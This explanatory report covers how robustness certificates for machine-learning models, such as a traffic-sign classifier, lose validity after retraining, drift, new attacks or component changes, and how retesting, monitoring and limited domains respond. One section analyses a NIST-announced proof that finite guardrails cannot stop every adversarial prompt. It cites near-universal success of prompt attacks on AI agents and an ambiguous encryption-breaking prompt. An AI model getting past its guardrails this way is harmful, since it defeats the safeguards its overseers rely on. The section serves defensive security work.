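A retrained model can fail on samples that the earlier model got right, even when the developer keeps the same data and network design. According to *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), models from separate training runs tend to have similar error rates but get different samples wrong.

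Further training can also improve one metric while sharply lowering another. Angioni and colleagues trained one model further with a method meant to prevent new errors on ordinary images. Its clean accuracy rose from 87.11% to 94.65%, but its robust accuracy fell from 59.35% to 15.95%. A developer who repeated only the clean test would have missed the drop in robustness.

Inputs can drift from the tested conditions while the model stays the same. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, note that models trained on signs from one region often do much worse in another, even on signs that nominally mean the same thing. A new camera can have a similar effect. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes a dataset of such shifts, which researchers produced by varying a real camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. It adds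 that simulated camera settings generalize poorly to real shifts. The maker of the sign classifier should therefore test a new camera with photographs it has taken.

A new attack shows that the earlier figure for accuracy under attack was too high, even though the model and the conditions in which it is used have not changed. A sound mathematical proof of robustness remains true, but it may not cover the new attack.

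The fourth kind of change is the replacement of an external component, which the maker may not know about. For example, a supplier could update the program that crops signs out of the camera image, and the new version might cut off the signs' edges. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest keeping a "bill of materials", a list of the software, models and datasets that a system depends on. If auditors cannot examine a supplier's component, they should state how this limits their conclusion.

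### Suspending results along the graph

The prerequisite graph shows which results a change puts in doubt. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Mark every test whose measurement the change could alter.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the marked tests and suspend every later result that relied on them.
3. Leave all other results in force.
4. Repeat the marked tests in order. Once they pass, restore the suspended results that the change could not have altered.

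Suppose the maker uses the version of the graph with two branches:

> clean accuracy → bad weather → tampering
>
> clean accuracy → response time

With the invented testing times used earlier, four events would have these effects:

| Event | Tests to repeat | Suspended until they pass | Results that stand | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars meet heavier fog than the test covered | Bad weather | Tampering | Clean accuracy, response time | 4 |
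| Somebody publishes a better sticker attack | Tampering | None | Clean accuracy, bad weather, response time | 40 |
| The maker changes the camera but not the image size | Clean accuracy, bad weather, tampering | Response time | None | 45 |
| The maker retrains the classifier | All four | None | None | 46 |

The camera changes the classifier's input but not how much arithmetic it does, so the maker can restore the response-time result without repeating the test. Retraining the same network design should hardly affect the response time either. But repeating the test after retraining takes only an hour and could catch a fault in converting the new model for the car's computer.

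Requiring a pass on one test before another, when the second doesn't depend on the first, causes unnecessary suspensions. In the maker's original sequence of four tests, response time came after tampering, so a new sticker attack would suspend the response-time result as well as the tampering result.

A change to the model usually affects every branch because all the tests measure the same model. A pass can stay valid only if its branch tests something other than the model. For example, a check for planted samples in the training data remains valid if the maker retrains on the same data.

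*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers need not verify a whole system again after replacing a component, provided the new one meets the same requirements that the rest of the system relies on. For the sign classifier, those requirements include the thresholds of the four tests, so the maker has to test a new classifier again but does not have to verify the display and the brakes again.

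Software can help find the affected evidence. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, consider a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. A false alarm is harmless only if the vehicle behind keeps enough distance to stop. On a factory floor where vehicles follow more closely, the safety argument could fail even though the model is unchanged.

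The prototype by Cheng and colleagues stores the argument as a tree, labels each piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance", and highlights the evidence that a change makes invalid. Engineers may then only need to update a figure, or they may have to collect more data. If the model is used for a different task, they may have to rebuild the argument. The tool can find only dependencies that somebody has recorded, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often it misses affected evidence.

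### The proof that NIST published

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a language model from answering prohibited requests. NIST concludes from it that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and that developers should abandon a "one and done" approach to security.

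Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules will leave some true statements unproved. The first version of the proof assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. The number of prohibited prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. The proof also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. It then runs as follows:

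1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prohibited prompts.
2. Write a program that searches through prohibited prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and then outputs x.
3. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n bits.
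4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never accept the statement, even for the prompts where it is true.

A second version covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Vassilev points out that these limits are so large that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every possible prompt.

The theorem proves less than the announcement suggests. The statements that the checker cannot confirm are about program length, which a filter doesn't need to know to block a prompt. A filter that refused every prompt would block all the prohibited ones, although it would be useless. The search program also needs a way to identify prohibited prompts, and a filter could use the same method to block them. Showing that some prompt will get past every useful filter requires a further argument about filters that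 must also let acceptable prompts through.

Vassilev's practical evidence is more convincing. He notes that "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a historical question, an academic one or a request for help with a crime. He also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

The proof is a good reason not to certify a language model as secure against all prompts before release. It doesn't rule out a narrower claim, such as that fewer than 5% of a specified set of attacks succeed. It gives no estimate of how many evading prompts exist or how hard they are to find, and it gives attackers no method for finding them. It also doesn't affect proofs about small pixel changes, because these cover a defined range of images rather than every possible prompt. A gate can still stop models that fail against known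 attacks.

NIST recommends that organizations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. But an updated guardrail may also block legitimate requests, so the tester needs to repeat the ordinary usefulness tests as well as the attacks.

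### Expiry dates and retesting after changes

An expiry date is the simplest limit on a certificate. Buyers can check it easily, and the maker can budget for the renewal, which would take 46 hours for the sign classifier. The maker also has to try new attacks at each renewal, even if the product hasn't changed. However, the inputs may drift a week after the test, or stay the same for years while the maker pays for renewals that reveal no problems.

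The certifier can instead require a retest after defined changes, such as new model weights, a new camera or sales in another country. Practitioners who commented on this in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues favoured retesting based on the risk and the importance of the change, rather than after every change. The certifier has to define these changes precisely, or the maker may describe a retraining as routine maintenance.

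Retesting takes a lot of work when a model changes often. Monthly retraining would require 552 hours of testing a year and new photographs for each test, to avoid the problems with reused test sets. It would also produce more false refusals. If each new version is adequate and has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all 12 pass is 28%. The maker could keep the last approved version in use after a failure, but only if that version still works under current conditions.

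Some small changes are cheaper to recertify. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of them. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, warn that a certificate from randomized smoothing may no longer hold for the compressed model. Their method reuses the old certificate and needs only enough new samples to estimate how much the compression changed the votes. If the winning answer had a share of at least pA and loses at most ζ, and pA − ζ is still above 0.5, the new radius is at least

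> R = σΦ⁻¹(pA − ζ)

In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius was 1.16. If compression lowers pA by at most 0.01, the guaranteed radius falls to 1.03. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the example of using 10,000 noisy samples instead of 100,000. Ugare and colleagues report certification up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying from scratch. The method suits compression because the original and compressed models rarely give different answers. After a full retraining, the answers may differ too often for the old certificate to help.

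### Monitoring that can suspend a certificate

Monitoring can reveal a problem between scheduled tests. A carmaker could compare the brightness and sharpness of incoming images with those of the test photographs, and suspend the certificate if they differ too much. But the monitor can't measure accuracy without correct labels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that a shift in the data doesn't necessarily make a system unsafe but may undermine the tests used to set the alarm threshold.

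False alarms are the main difficulty. If the carmaker checks 10,000 cars once a day and 0.1% of checks give a false alarm, it will get ten false alarms a day. Owotogbe and colleagues advise checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence of lost robustness. Staff therefore have to investigate alarms, and the system has to keep enough records for them to reconstruct what happened.

An individual car can react faster than the certifier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes a monitor that switches control from a learned system to a simpler, verified one. A sign reader could similarly stop showing a speed limit and tell the driver to watch the signs. A false alarm would do little harm because the response affects only one car, whereas suspending the certificate affects every car with the same model.

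Another possibility is to switch models. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023) proposes assessing models in use and replacing them when necessary to keep properties such as privacy and fairness stable. Under a gated scheme, the replacement would have to pass all the tests in advance, so the maker would pay to certify at least two models.

### Certificates for a limited operational domain

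A certifier can also restrict where and when a certificate applies. Advai, a company that stress-tests AI systems, gives an example in *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, on the UK government's website. The company exposes a system to natural and adversarial perturbations, then sets operating limits at the points beyond which it is likely to fail.

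The sign classifier's robust accuracy is 86% in medium-severity weather. If it fell to 70% in heavy weather, the 85% threshold would limit the certificate to medium severity. That limit protects drivers only if the car can recognize heavy fog and stop relying on the classifier. Limiting the certificate to certain countries is easier to enforce because the car can determine its location. Neither limit works against stickers, since an attacker can choose a sign within the permitted domain.

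The case study is Advai's own account and contains no measurements, so it can't show whether the limits prevented failures. Advai acknowledges that its tests are not exhaustive, require experts and need continuous re-evaluation. The customer also has to decide how much risk to accept, and limits that are too strict make the system less useful.

### The case for a fixed certificate

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that a certificate based only on tests before deployment poorly suits systems that change afterwards. Anisetti and colleagues likewise want certification to follow a model's changes throughout its life. One alternative is to forbid changes and certify one fixed version permanently.

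If version 3.2 passed a certain test on a certain date, that will always be true, even if it becomes weaker evidence of the model's current performance. Freezing the model lets a buyer or accident investigator establish exactly which version passed, and prevents the maker from replacing it with an untested one. It also avoids the new errors that Angioni and colleagues found even when a better model replaced an older one.

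A fixed certificate suits a model that inspects bolts in one factory, with the same camera and lighting every day. The maker of a model used on public roads needs to be able to repair a weakness when somebody discovers a new attack. The maker could keep each version fixed for a year, which would reduce testing from 552 hours to 46. It would replace a version early only if an attack or a change in conditions brought that version below a threshold.
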